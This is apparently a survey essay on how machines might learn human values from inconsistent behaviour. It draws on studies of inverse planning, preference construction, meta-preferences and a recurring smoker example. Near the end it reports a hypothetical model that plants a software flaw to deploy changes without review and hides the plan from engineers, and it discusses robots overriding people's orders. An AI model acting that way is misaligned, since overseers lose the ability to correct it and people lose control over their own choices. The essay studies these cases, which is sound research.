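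In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had GPT-4o write 20 hypotheses about a person's tastes, then estimate how likely the person was to take each possible next step under each hypothesis. Their system used Bayes' rule to combine these estimates with what the person did.

In one test, a simulated person walks away from a Chinese restaurant until the Japanese one comes into view, sees that it is closed and goes back to eat Chinese food. The best explanation is that they like Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. The system gave this hypothesis a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when told to reason step by step. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, the system's probability fell to 0.3%, and it favoured explanations such as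 having no strong preference.

In a more open-ended test, a colleague tries to work out what a simulated office worker likes to eat. In three of four scenes, the worker eats something other than a favourite food because of illness or a lack of options. The system assigned a 37.1% probability to the worker's real tastes for Thai and Indian food. The language model alone assigned them 4.7%, and mostly inferred that the worker liked plain or comfort food.

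Gelpí and colleagues also used MMToM-QA, a set of questions about people searching for things in an apartment. These are the percentages of correct answers about what the person was looking for:

| What the person believes | Human participants | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with inverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something true | 85.8 | 48.0 | 78.4 |
| Something false | 76.7 | 42.7 | 46.6 |
| Something they have just corrected | 65.0 | 2.7 | 80.4 |
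| All questions, including a fourth type | 74.0 | 34.0 | 67.5 |

Inverse planning nearly doubled GPT-4's overall score but hardly helped when the person had a false belief. That is a serious weakness for value learning, because the learner has to separate what people want from what they wrongly believe.

A second system has a language model write a small simulation of the person and their surroundings. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested it on pictures with written instructions. In one maze, a player walks towards a key. The player is probably after gem B if each key opens only one door, but gem A becomes about as likely if a key can open every door of its colour. People and the system changed their answers when the instructions changed, but the ordinary language models still favoured B.

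Ying and colleagues compared the system's answers with people's. The correlation was 0.75 for questions about what someone choosing between food trucks wanted, and 0.80 for questions about what that person believed. For OpenAI's o3 model, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.52. The explicit calculation was essential, since the correlations fell to 0.19 and 0.03 when a language model had to guess the answers from the same simulation.

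These scores measure agreement with human observers, because Ying and colleagues think such questions have no "ground-truth" answer. The system assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational. It can represent a smoker who is wrong about light cigarettes, but it cannot represent temptation.

Newer systems make far fewer mistakes on tests of this kind. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports an error rate of about 12% across MMToM-QA and two similar tests. Among 40 of the failures, 27 came from faulty reasoning about beliefs or what would have happened otherwise, and 13 came from misreading or losing track of the scene.

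But the tests cover a narrower range of situations than everyday life. *Who Knows What* (2026) points out that two earlier systems assume the person is looking for an object in a household. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) found that when people do things together, a model has to represent their relationship to explain how observers judge their goals. For example, a smoker who joins a colleague outside may care more about the colleague's company than about smoking.

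### Testing what people say

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tests whether an assistant can keep up with a user's changing preferences. It contains 2,939 conversations, each spread over several sessions, in which a preference may be established, uncertain or revised. The users are simulated because records of real conversations don't reliably show when someone changed their mind. Human reviewers checked 500 examples and could recognise the three states. But changing a preference isn't the same as making a mistake, so the test doesn't show how well an assistant would understand a real person who keeps breaking their own resolutions.

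The language model doing the interpreting can also be inconsistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to put prices on a person's preferences for flights, apartments and hotels. If a model estimates that someone would pay $200 for one flight and $150 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $50 to switch to the better one. Ford and colleagues found large, persistent departures from this consistency, which a learner could mistake for contradictions in the person.

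A learner that uses language takes on normative assumptions in two ways. If it relies on what people say about themselves, it has to assume that their words express their values, at least when they are calm and sincere. If it uses a language model to interpret behaviour, it also takes in ideas about mistakes from the model's training text. This may be a practical way to supply the assumptions people share when they interpret one another, such as that throwing away a full pack of cigarettes expresses a wish to quit. But the text also contains prejudices, and Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may suggest biased or stereotyped explanations.

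### Inferring one value from another

People also have many values that they never get a chance to express. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. A scorpion would threaten the cousin's health, which the cousin almost certainly values. De Font-Reaulx argues that a machine could make similar inferences, because people value many things for what they lead to.

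The paper's formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impacts on other outcomes

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. With two possibilities, x and not-x, the impact of o simplifies to

[V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x if o happens) − P(x if o doesn't happen)]

where the probabilities are the person's own. Suppose Miriam values avoiding flu at 100 more than catching it, and believes that a vaccine raises her chance of avoiding it from 90% to 96%. The impact is 100 × 0.06, or 6. If she dislikes the injection by 2, being vaccinated is worth 4 to her. If she were already immune, the impact would be 0 and she would rather skip it.

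The inference also works in reverse. If Miriam gets the vaccine despite disliking injections, she probably cares about avoiding flu. De Font-Reaulx objects that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may instead infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. A helper that made this inference might book her another vaccination when she was already immune. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that many machine learning systems represent preferences as single numbers derived more or less directly from choices. Such a number can record how much Miriam values the vaccine, but not whether she values it for itself or as a way to avoid flu.

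This could help with the smoker. Someone who exercises, attends check-ups and talks about seeing their grandchildren grow up probably values their health, which is some evidence against the idea that they are happy to smoke. But the formula also needs r(o), the value of smoking for its own sake, and other values don't determine how much someone enjoys a cigarette. The learner still has to get the most basic values from another source.

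When a person has false beliefs, the formula can give two values for the same choice. Suppose a smoker values the enjoyment of a light cigarette at 3 and thinks that light cigarettes do no harm. By the smoker's own beliefs, the cigarette is worth 3. If they value avoiding the expected harm to their health at 5, it is worth −2 once their beliefs are corrected. De Font-Reaulx asks whether a machine should help such a person smoke, and leaves the question open. Choosing between the two values requires a normative assumption.

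The method also assumes that people's values fit together rationally. De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience research that explains much of human motivation as calculations of expected value. This research supports the idea that people connect means with ends, but someone can care about their health without ever connecting it with what they eat for lunch.

### When inconsistency is really a trade-off

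Some apparent contradictions come from caring about several things at once. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who considers speed twice as important as saving fuel. A route through the city scores −1.8 for speed and −2.0 for fuel, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. With weights of 2 and 1, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway even though it is slower and speed matters more to them.

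If the motorway's fuel score falls to −1.6 the next day, its total becomes −5.8 and the driver goes through the city. Both days' choices fit any weight on speed between about 1.3 and 2.7 times the weight on fuel, though an observer who saw only the choices might think the driver was erratic. If the driver had done the opposite on each day, no pair of weights would fit, and the learner would have to look for a mistake or a value it had missed, such as wanting to pass a friend's house.

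The method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues has two stages. The learner first works out what each value means in practice from comparisons of how much better one route is than another, for example for speed alone and for fuel alone. It then applies maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to each person's choices to infer how they weigh these values against one another.

In a simulation of firefighters who weigh professionalism against saving as many lives as possible, the method recovered the weights almost perfectly. In a simulation based on Shanghai's roads, it reproduced the drivers' routes but sometimes got their weights wrong:

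| Value | True weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Saving fuel | 0 | 0.15 |
| Comfort | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Speed | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The error arose because faster roads also tended to use less fuel, so different weights could explain the same routes. It does no harm on these roads. But if a new type of car used less fuel on slow roads, a helper using the learned weights might send this driver on a slower route to save fuel, which the driver doesn't care about.

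The simulated people in these tests chose rationally according to their own weights. The method also assumes that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value and combines values by adding them up. Its main normative assumption is the list of values, which someone has to draw up beforehand. With a long enough list, a learner could explain any lapse as a trade-off between values.

If the smoker smokes when colleagues are outside but not when alone, they may be trading some of their health for company. If they resolve at breakfast not to smoke and then light a cigarette alone at nine that evening, temptation seems a better explanation. But a learner could interpret this as a trade-off too if its list of values included "relief at nine in the evening", so someone has to decide whether that relief belongs on the list.

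A preference can also stay the same while its relevance changes. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether assistants recognise this. Each test pairs the same preference and request with two situations, one where the preference should guide the answer and one where the assistant should set it aside. For instance, someone who likes short answers may still want every step when they ask how to treat a burn. A learner that didn't consider the situation might conclude that they no longer like short answers.

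Circular preferences may have a similar explanation. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) looks at language models that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles can come from a mixture of several consistent rankings, though researchers usually treat them as random error around a single ranking. Suppose someone ranks three foods cake, toast, pasta a third of the time; toast, pasta, cake another third; and pasta, cake, toast the remaining third. They will choose cake over toast, toast over pasta, and pasta over cake, each two-thirds of the time. The paper's evidence comes from language models, so it doesn't establish how often human cycles arise this way.

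### Judgements based on false beliefs

People can also judge what a machine does, and much of the training of language models relies on such judgments. But people may misunderstand what they are judging. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave good ratings when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that takes such a rating literally will reward putting the hand there. If it knows that the evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, it can reward grasping instead.

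In Lang and Forré's model, the evaluator cares about certain features of an outcome and adds up their values:

rating = sum of (amount of each feature the evaluator believes is present × its value)

The learner knows what the evaluator believed and uses the ratings to work out the value of each feature. It then calculates

true value = sum of (amount of each feature actually present × its value)

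One of their examples involves computer code. Here it is in a simplified form, with invented ratings:

| Program | What it contains | What the evaluator believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Working code with a security flaw | Working code with a security flaw | −3 |
| B | Working code with a security flaw | Working code | 5 |

The two programs have the same features, so the evaluator seems inconsistent. A learner that allowed only for random error might average the ratings and conclude that such code is worth 1. A learner that knows the evaluator missed the flaw in B can infer that working code is worth 5 and a flaw is worth −8, so B is worth −3, like A.

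If the evaluator had never noticed a flaw in the programs, their ratings would be consistent with any value they might place on flaws. The learner could even conclude that the evaluator likes them. One flaw that the evaluator spots is enough to show whether they like or dislike flaws, even if they miss others.

Lang and Forré prove a general condition under which this ambiguity disappears. It is enough that the learner can reproduce the features of every possible outcome by adding and subtracting multiples of what the evaluator believed about the outcomes they rated. In another example, a child rates four stories:

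| What the story contains | Rating |
|---|---|
| Rule-breaking and a moral lesson | −3 |
| Events out of order and a moral lesson | 1 |
| Something scary and a moral lesson | 0 |
| Three times as much out of order and twice as much moral lesson | 4 |

The second and fourth ratings give a value of 2 for events out of order and −1 for moral lessons. The others then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. Without the third story, the learner couldn't work out the value of scariness unless it already knew of a link between the values, such as that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons by the same amount.

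These exact answers depend on the learner knowing what the evaluator believed, which Lang and Forré acknowledge is unrealistic. They prove that a less exact model also works if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but haven't tested this.

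The normative assumption is that ratings express what the evaluator values, apart from the effects of false beliefs. But an evaluator may give high ratings to answers they know are flattering and still regret rewarding them. The learner can also be wrong about what someone believed. Suppose the learner already knows that working code is worth 5. If it wrongly thinks that the evaluator noticed the flaw in program B, it will conclude that the evaluator doesn't mind security flaws.

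## Whether a person has one set of intended values

The methods so far assume that a person already has a set of intended values for the learner to find. But if people make up some of their preferences when asked, a learner could model every error correctly and still have nothing definite to infer about those preferences.

### Preferences made up on the spot

Armstrong and Mindermann's example of the social security numbers comes from an experiment with 55 business students, which Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). The students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. Then they stated the most they would pay for it. A random draw decided which of their answers counted, so they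 had a reason to answer honestly.

Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Each group had only about 11 people, so these averages are rough, but the numbers had a statistically significant effect on the offers for all six products.

Yet the students ranked similar products consistently, with more than 95% valuing the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. A learner that saw one student's answers would find no inconsistency in them and could fit a reward function to them neatly. With a different social security number, the same student would probably have given different amounts that were just as consistent.

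Perhaps the students just didn't know what keyboards cost. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues turned to something with no market price, an unpleasant noise that people had already heard. In one experiment, 90 students named the payment they would want for listening to it again for 100, 300 or 600 seconds. Their social security numbers affected these prices too, and so did the order of the questions:

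| Length of noise | Price if the shortest came first | Price if the longest came first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups sensibly wanted more money for longer noises. But each student's first price was partly arbitrary, and the later prices had to fit with it. A student who first asked for $3.78 for the shortest noise had to ask for more for the longer ones, while a student who first asked for $5.16 for the longest had to ask for less for the shorter ones.

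Trading with other people didn't remove the effect. When students bid against one another for the chance to earn money by listening, the bids within each group converged over nine rounds. They settled higher in groups that had first considered a payment of $1 than in groups that had first considered 10 cents. A learner therefore can't take agreement among people as proof that they have found the true value.

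However, the students also ranked the noise among other nuisances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk has gone off, and neither the digits nor the order of the questions changed its rank. So these experiments are better evidence against fixed prices than against fixed likes and dislikes. But in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely and colleagues report cases where people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

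*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a critique of how economists handle such findings, describes two more experiments. In one, students valued a coffee mug at $7.12 if they already owned it and at $3.12 if they were choosing between the mug and money. In the other, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked more chocolate bars and fewer apples, whatever time of day the snack would arrive. In both cases the answers conflict, but nothing in them shows which one is the mistake. By contrast, when someone pays more than they need to for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing, almost everyone would agree on what the mistake is.

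If people don't always have a ready-made preference, someone has to say what should count as their values. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have given at least five answers.

### What choices reveal

Economists have traditionally taken people's values to be whatever their choices reveal. These *revealed preferences* can conflict with *stated preferences*, which come from what people say, as they do for the smoker. Armstrong's post *Learning (meta-)preferences* points out that a machine which assumes people know their true rewards could legitimately treat either set of preferences as the true one.

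The economist Douglas Bernheim makes the best case for choices in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016). He argues that people weigh up the different parts of their lives only when they have a reason to, and that their judgement depends on what that reason is. Someone who chooses for themselves is trying to pick the option that is best for them overall, which is exactly the judgement a helper needs when choosing on their behalf. Someone who answers a survey is trying to find words that fit a question. In Bernheim's example, a woman called Norma says at a party that wine would make her happier than soda, and then takes the soda because she has to drive home. Her statement about happiness didn't take the drive into account.

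What people say about themselves can mislead in other ways. People who have had a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to a bag outside the body, report being about as happy as everyone else, yet many would pay large sums to reverse it. In pilot surveys that Bernheim helped to run, very few people rated their present happiness below 4 out of 7, but many rated their past happiness that low. People may not like to admit that they are sad now. A smoker who tells an interviewer "I want to quit" may likewise say so because it is the respectable answer.

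Choices also conflict with one another. The smoker might pay for a cupboard with a time lock at breakfast, then pay a neighbour for a cigarette at nine in the evening. Armstrong adds that many addicts choose to keep taking a drug but, before they first tried it, would have chosen never to start. Defining a person's values as "whatever they choose" therefore doesn't work unless someone also specifies which choice counts.

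### What remains without the mistakes

Many behavioural economists therefore want to set aside the choices that are mistakes and respect the rest. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this *preference purification*. Bernheim notes that it risks being circular, because economists often define a mistake as a choice that conflicts with a person's true preferences and then infer the true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes.

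Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstands its consequences. Suppose Norma has to choose between two closed boxes. She picks the yellow one because she remembers bananas in it, but it contains pears, which she likes less than the apples in the red box. She is wrong about what is in the box, but that doesn't show anything is wrong with her taste in fruit. A smoker who thinks "light" cigarettes are harmless makes the same kind of mistake.

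The choices that survive may still conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, deal with this through a cautious rule:

x is better than y for a person if they never choose y when x is available

If someone's informed choices put the value of an object anywhere between $3 and $5, the rule implies only that owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to them. The smoker never pays $15 for a pack that is on sale for $10, so by this rule the cheaper purchase is better for them. But at breakfast they choose a smoke-free evening, and at nine that night they choose a cigarette, so the rule doesn't rank smoking tonight against not smoking.

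The approach could rank the smoker's breakfast resolution above the evening choices if those choices were mistakes. According to Infante and colleagues, Bernheim and Rangel at one point suggested setting aside choices made in conditions that impair a person's ability to do what they want. A craving might well be such a condition. Under Bernheim's later test, though, the evening choices wouldn't be mistakes as long as the smoker knows what cigarettes do. Whether the helper should side with the breakfast resolution or is left with no ranking therefore depends entirely on how a mistake is defined.

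Infante and colleagues have a deeper objection to purification. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria puts at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who has all of Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is. But there may be no formula for weighing enjoyment against health, and if his reasons don't settle the choice, he can take whatever is at the front without reasoning badly. Joe's choices would then still depend on the display after all his mistakes were corrected.

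Infante and colleagues argue that insisting a fixed preference must be left over once errors are removed means picturing a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists explain the shell in detail, but they have no psychological account of how the agent inside forms its consistent preferences.

This objection applies more strongly to some versions of purification than to others. Bernheim doesn't need an inner agent, since he regards "true preferences" as fictions and accepts that some comparisons have no answer. *The econ within or the econ above* offers a different defence. It separates procedural rationality, which is roughly about how people reason, from structural rationality, which is roughly about whether their attitudes fit together. An economist could use structural rationality as a standard for Joe's preferences without claiming that Joe has an inner agent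 who already meets it. However, "always cake" and "always fruit" are both consistent, so the cafeteria can't determine from consistency alone which preference is Joe's.

Infante and colleagues propose a more modest use of the same techniques, which they call *regularisation*. For example, a doctor might have to treat an unconscious patient whose earlier answers about risky treatments contradict one another. The doctor may make those answers consistent to reach a decision, provided nobody claims that the patient already held the consistent set of preferences. A learner that fits one reward function to an inconsistent person could describe its result in the same way.

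### What a better-informed person would want

Purification starts from the choices people actually make, whereas *ideal preference* theories start from the choices they would make if they knew more and had thought longer. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) recommends these theories as a promising basis for the goals of a very powerful machine, partly because of the risks of using people's present desires instead. Those desires are incoherent, so no world could satisfy them all. If a machine were told to satisfy as many of them as possible, the easiest way might be to rewire everyone's brain so that they wanted only to lie quietly on the ground.

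The best-known proposal of this kind in AI is Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, from 2004. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where those extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they don't. The proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but in a natural version for one person, the machine would act only on conclusions the person would reach by many different routes of reflection.

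Inferring intended values is attractive because people already treat their own views as open to correction. They ask for advice, sleep on decisions and are glad when somebody talks them out of a prejudice. A machine that acted only on their present opinions would preserve errors they would like to correct.

Appealing to an idealised self also gives the learner a definite target. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) discusses Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. The goal never changes, but the machine's beliefs about those values improve as it learns about the person who wrote them down. The envelope could describe the values of the person's idealised self, as long as every sound way of reflecting would lead to the same values.

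That condition may fail. The statistician Leonard Savage left an unusually clear record of one attempt to correct his own preferences, which Infante and colleagues retell. It concerns the Allais paradox. Savage first preferred a certain $500,000 (gamble 1) to a 10% chance of $2,500,000 with an 89% chance of $500,000 (gamble 2). But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 (gamble 4) to an 11% chance of $500,000 (gamble 3). Together these preferences broke his own theory of rational choice. He then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

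| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Savage decided to ignore tickets 12 to 100, because they pay the same in gamble 1 as in gamble 2, and the same in gamble 3 as in gamble 4. For the other eleven tickets, choosing between gambles 1 and 2 is identical to choosing between gambles 3 and 4. He found that he preferred a sure $500,000 to ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000, so he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error.

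Infante and colleagues accept that Savage was entitled to do this, but doubt that he had discovered what he really preferred all along. He had used a third inclination to overrule one of the first two. Someone who trusted their preference for gamble 4 more could keep it, switch from gamble 1 to gamble 2, and be just as consistent.

The noise experiments raise a similar worry. In one, all 44 students considered payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents, each for a different noise. Those who started with 10 cents wanted 45 cents for the last noise, and those who started with 90 wanted 63. If the order of arguments affects people as the order of those prices did, an idealised smoker's conclusion could depend on which arguments they heard first. Nobody has shown that careful reflection is this sensitive to order, and it may well not be, but a theory of ideal preferences depends on its being less so.

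An idealised version of a person may also lack authority over the actual person. A smoker who had read every study and lost every craving might find bars tedious and prefer early nights. The actual smoker could reasonably ask why the preferences of someone so different should decide how they spend their evenings.

### A synthesis guided by meta-preferences

Armstrong would rather take the standard of correction from the person as they are now. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing not to want cigarettes. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, the machine starts with revealed preferences and adjusts them:

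reward function = revealed preferences + correction for bias

Something counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one. The machine corrects for a smoker's craving if the smoker disowns it, but not if the smoker is content and says the craving is part of the pleasure. This criterion avoids the economist's problem of deciding from outside which choices are mistakes.

Meta-preferences can also give the wrong result, so Armstrong allows further levels. Most people would agree that the arrival of a third option shouldn't change their choice between the first two. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser joked about this by ordering apple pie instead of blueberry, then switching to blueberry when he heard there was also cherry. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake breaks the same rule, because the guest would choose a different slice if the largest were removed. The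 guest can approve of the rule in general but prefer to set it aside at dinner, which is a preference about a meta-preference.

The synthesis starts from what Armstrong calls *proto-preferences*. In the discussion below another post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he defines a proto-preference as a mental model of a situation together with a label that makes one outcome better or worse than another. Examples are the smoker's picture of a cigarette on the balcony, labelled "good", and their picture of a grandchild's wedding. The machine combines proto-preferences, guided by the meta-preferences. Armstrong would keep even the overruled ones at a low weight, because once a machine routinely discards parts of what people want, it is hard to predict where it would stop.

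The main objection in that discussion is that proto-preferences are as hard to identify as preferences. When the smoker imagines what a colleague wants, the smoker's brain contains a model of the colleague, with its own labels. A machine reading that brain has to know that those labels aren't the smoker's. Armstrong replies that a machine could look inside the process, as in the poker example, and assume that the labels it finds there correspond to the person's values. He concedes that using neuroscience this way is mostly science fiction for now.

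It is also unclear why a person's meta-preferences, their wishes about their own wishes, should take priority. Armstrong assumes for simplicity that they do and admits that he doesn't know how to weigh the levels otherwise. A meta-preference can be wiser than the wish it concerns, but it can also come from a disapproving parent, so someone brought up to be ashamed of dancing may wish not to enjoy it. And because people rarely have meta-preferences worked out before they are asked, the machine could shape them by its choice of questions. Asking "Do you want a drug to run your life?" or "Do you want other people to run your life?" could lead the same smoker to opposite conclusions about smoking. Armstrong suggests relying on evidence that the machine can no longer influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year.

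### Reasons, roles and norms

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong place to start. A preference ranks one option above another without giving the reasons, and without the reasons a machine can't tell how the person would want the ranking to extend to something new.

They model a decision in three stages. The person first *evaluates* the options by several separate standards, such as health, friendship or honesty, then *commensurates* by weighing those standards against one another as far as possible, and finally *decides*. The second stage may not produce a complete ranking. Suppose someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. If the options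 were exactly equal, adding a small bribe to one would settle the choice, but here it wouldn't.

If a person has no complete ranking, a machine can't maximise it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each machine instead follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected agree on those standards. People already do something like this. A pharmacist, a bartender and a doctor follow different standards for dealing properly with a smoker, and none of them needs to know all of the smoker's values.

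This shifts much of the problem without solving it. A good assistant has to understand what the person wants, so it still has to interpret the smoker's resolution at breakfast and request for cigarettes in the evening. People also disagree about roles. Some would call an assistant that fetches the cigarettes respectful, while others would call it negligent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people with very different values can still agree on norms that benefit them all, as they do with many laws. Such agreement is more plausible on rules against theft than on the details of how to help someone with a habit they half want to keep.

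### Five verdicts on one smoker

Suppose a smoker understands the risks, wishes they didn't want cigarettes, and decides at breakfast to quit, but still smokes on 90 evenings out of 100. At nine in the evening, they ask a household robot to fetch a pack.

| What counts as the smoker's values | What follows for the robot |
|---|---|
| What choices reveal | Fetch the pack, if the most frequent choice counts |
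| What remains without the mistakes | No ranking if only misunderstandings are mistakes; don't fetch it if giving in to a craving is one too |
| What the smoker would want if better informed and more reflective | Probably don't fetch it, unless reflection would lead them to accept the habit |
| A synthesis guided by meta-preferences | Don't fetch it, but give the pleasure of smoking some weight |
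| The norms of the robot's role | An assistant might mention the resolution and then go; a coach hired to help them quit would refuse |

If the smoker is instead contented, knows the risks and doesn't want to stop, then choices, purified choices and meta-preferences all favour fetching the pack, as do most ideas of what an assistant should do. Only the idealised preferences might not, if the smoker would quit after much more thought. A designer who finds it obvious that the robot should leave this smoker alone has a reason to be wary of extrapolating far, while one who thinks nearly everybody would eventually regret smoking has a reason to extrapolate further.

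Deciding what a person values doesn't settle what the robot may do, either. Hausman accepts purified preferences as a measure of how well off people are, but he objects to some of the ways governments would steer people towards them, because steering someone by exploiting their weaknesses takes away some of their control over their own decisions. The robot could therefore conclude that the smoker's values favour quitting and still be wrong to hide the pack.

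### Which disagreements facts could settle

More evidence about the smoker would help with some of these disagreements. If the smoker believes that light cigarettes are harmless, someone can correct the belief and see whether the choices change. If the smoker says "I want to quit" only because it is the respectable answer, they may not say it in private. Offering to sell them a time-locked cupboard would test whether they will pay to keep the resolution they make at breakfast. Researchers could also test part of the theory of ideal preferences by giving similar smokers the same arguments in different orders and checking whether they end up with the same preferences. If they did, there would be more reason to think that a person has one set of intended values.

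Other disagreements would remain after all of this, including the choice between breakfast and nine o'clock, whether a person's wish about what to want outranks their other wishes, and how much thinking a person can do before the result no longer represents them. Petersen treats which values a machine should learn as an ethical question that would persist even if engineers could teach a machine any values they liked.

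If no one else makes these decisions, the machine's designers will make them by default, perhaps without noticing, when they choose an error model. A professional can make some of them for a client, as the doctor does for the unconscious patient. For machines that many people use, legislatures or the users themselves could set the rules. Infante and colleagues prefer to think of public officials as the citizens' agents, and they point out that people who know their choices depend on the circumstances may still want those choices respected.

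For many purposes, asking the smoker is the best available answer. They could tell the robot in advance what to do when they ask for a pack, much as some gamblers ask casinos to turn them away. But the instruction would depend on when they gave it. At breakfast they might tell the robot to refuse, and at nine they might tell it to ignore anything they said at breakfast, so somebody still has to decide when to ask.

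## When the learner is far more capable than the people it learns from

In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, recalls fearing around 2015 that a robot told to clean up a room would also clear away a beautiful house of cards, because it would lack the information that people care about such things. Google's Gemini model now has that information.

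More intelligence clearly helps with this kind of common sense, with predicting people, and with thinking of explanations for what they do. It also helps a learner ask better questions. Soares imagines a machine that spends its first week asking how people feel about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation. It asks whether happy-looking figures need brains only after the programmers have lost interest. A machine that understood people well would ask about brains first, but it would still need normative assumptions to interpret the answers.

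Knowing what people want also does not make a machine pursue it. Dragan describes a model whose training rewards it for getting changes to a company's software deployed. While engineers review every change, the model scores best by writing changes they like. Once it can run experiments without review, it may score better by planting a flaw that lets it deploy any change later. A model clever enough to find this plan would also know that the engineers would object, which gives it a reason to hide the plan. If it instead believed that they wanted as many changes as possible, it would have no reason to hide anything, and they could correct it.

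Developers could try asking the model what people want and making its answer the goal. Dragan considers this promising but not yet easy. She asked a model whether it would make people merely think they were happy if real happiness were very costly to provide. When she asked for a yes or no with an explanation, it said no, because the happiness would be fake, but it said yes when she asked only for a yes or no.

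### When a machine should disobey

A machine that understands someone's values better than their orders express them could serve that person better by sometimes disobeying. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's values from the orders and then does what seems best. They measure the difference by the *autonomy advantage*:

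autonomy advantage = average reward from the robot's own choice − average reward from following the order

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational café customer with β = 1 values tea 1.39 units more than coffee, and so orders tea on 80% of mornings. A robot that has learned this preference brings tea every day. It corrects the customer's mistake on one morning in five, which is better than the customer's own ordering by an average of about 0.28 units per morning.

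Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with the right model of the person never does worse on average than an obedient one, if it acts on the average of the values it considers possible. The two do equally well only if they always act alike. The best robot obeys every order only if the person always gives the best order. With enough experience, the robot follows an order only when the order is right. It eventually gains most from disobeying the most irrational people, though it also takes longer to learn what they want.

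These results depend on what the robot's model includes. Suppose the customer orders coffee only after a bad night's sleep, when coffee is worth 2 units more to them than tea. A robot whose model leaves out sleep would treat those orders as slips and bring tea, for an average *disadvantage* of 0.4. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models left out relevant features could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models also included irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary, but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Designers who are unsure what matters to people should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

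The smoker is a worse case. Suppose they want to quit, but cravings lead them to ask the robot for cigarettes on 90 evenings out of 100, and on the other ten they tell it not to buy any. A robot that allows only for random error would treat the ten refusals as mistakes and buy cigarettes anyway, overruling the smoker each time they acted on their resolution to quit.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is wrong. The robot starts by obeying every order, and checks each time whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence. If it picks the values that best explain the evidence, it should nearly always pass this test, because a single order is best explained by values that make it the right order. If it often fails, its model probably leaves something out, so it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better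 than one without the test when its model was missing features, and just as well when no features were missing. But the test wouldn't help the smoker, because a fondness for cigarettes explains each request well.

### Why uncertainty may not keep the off switch working

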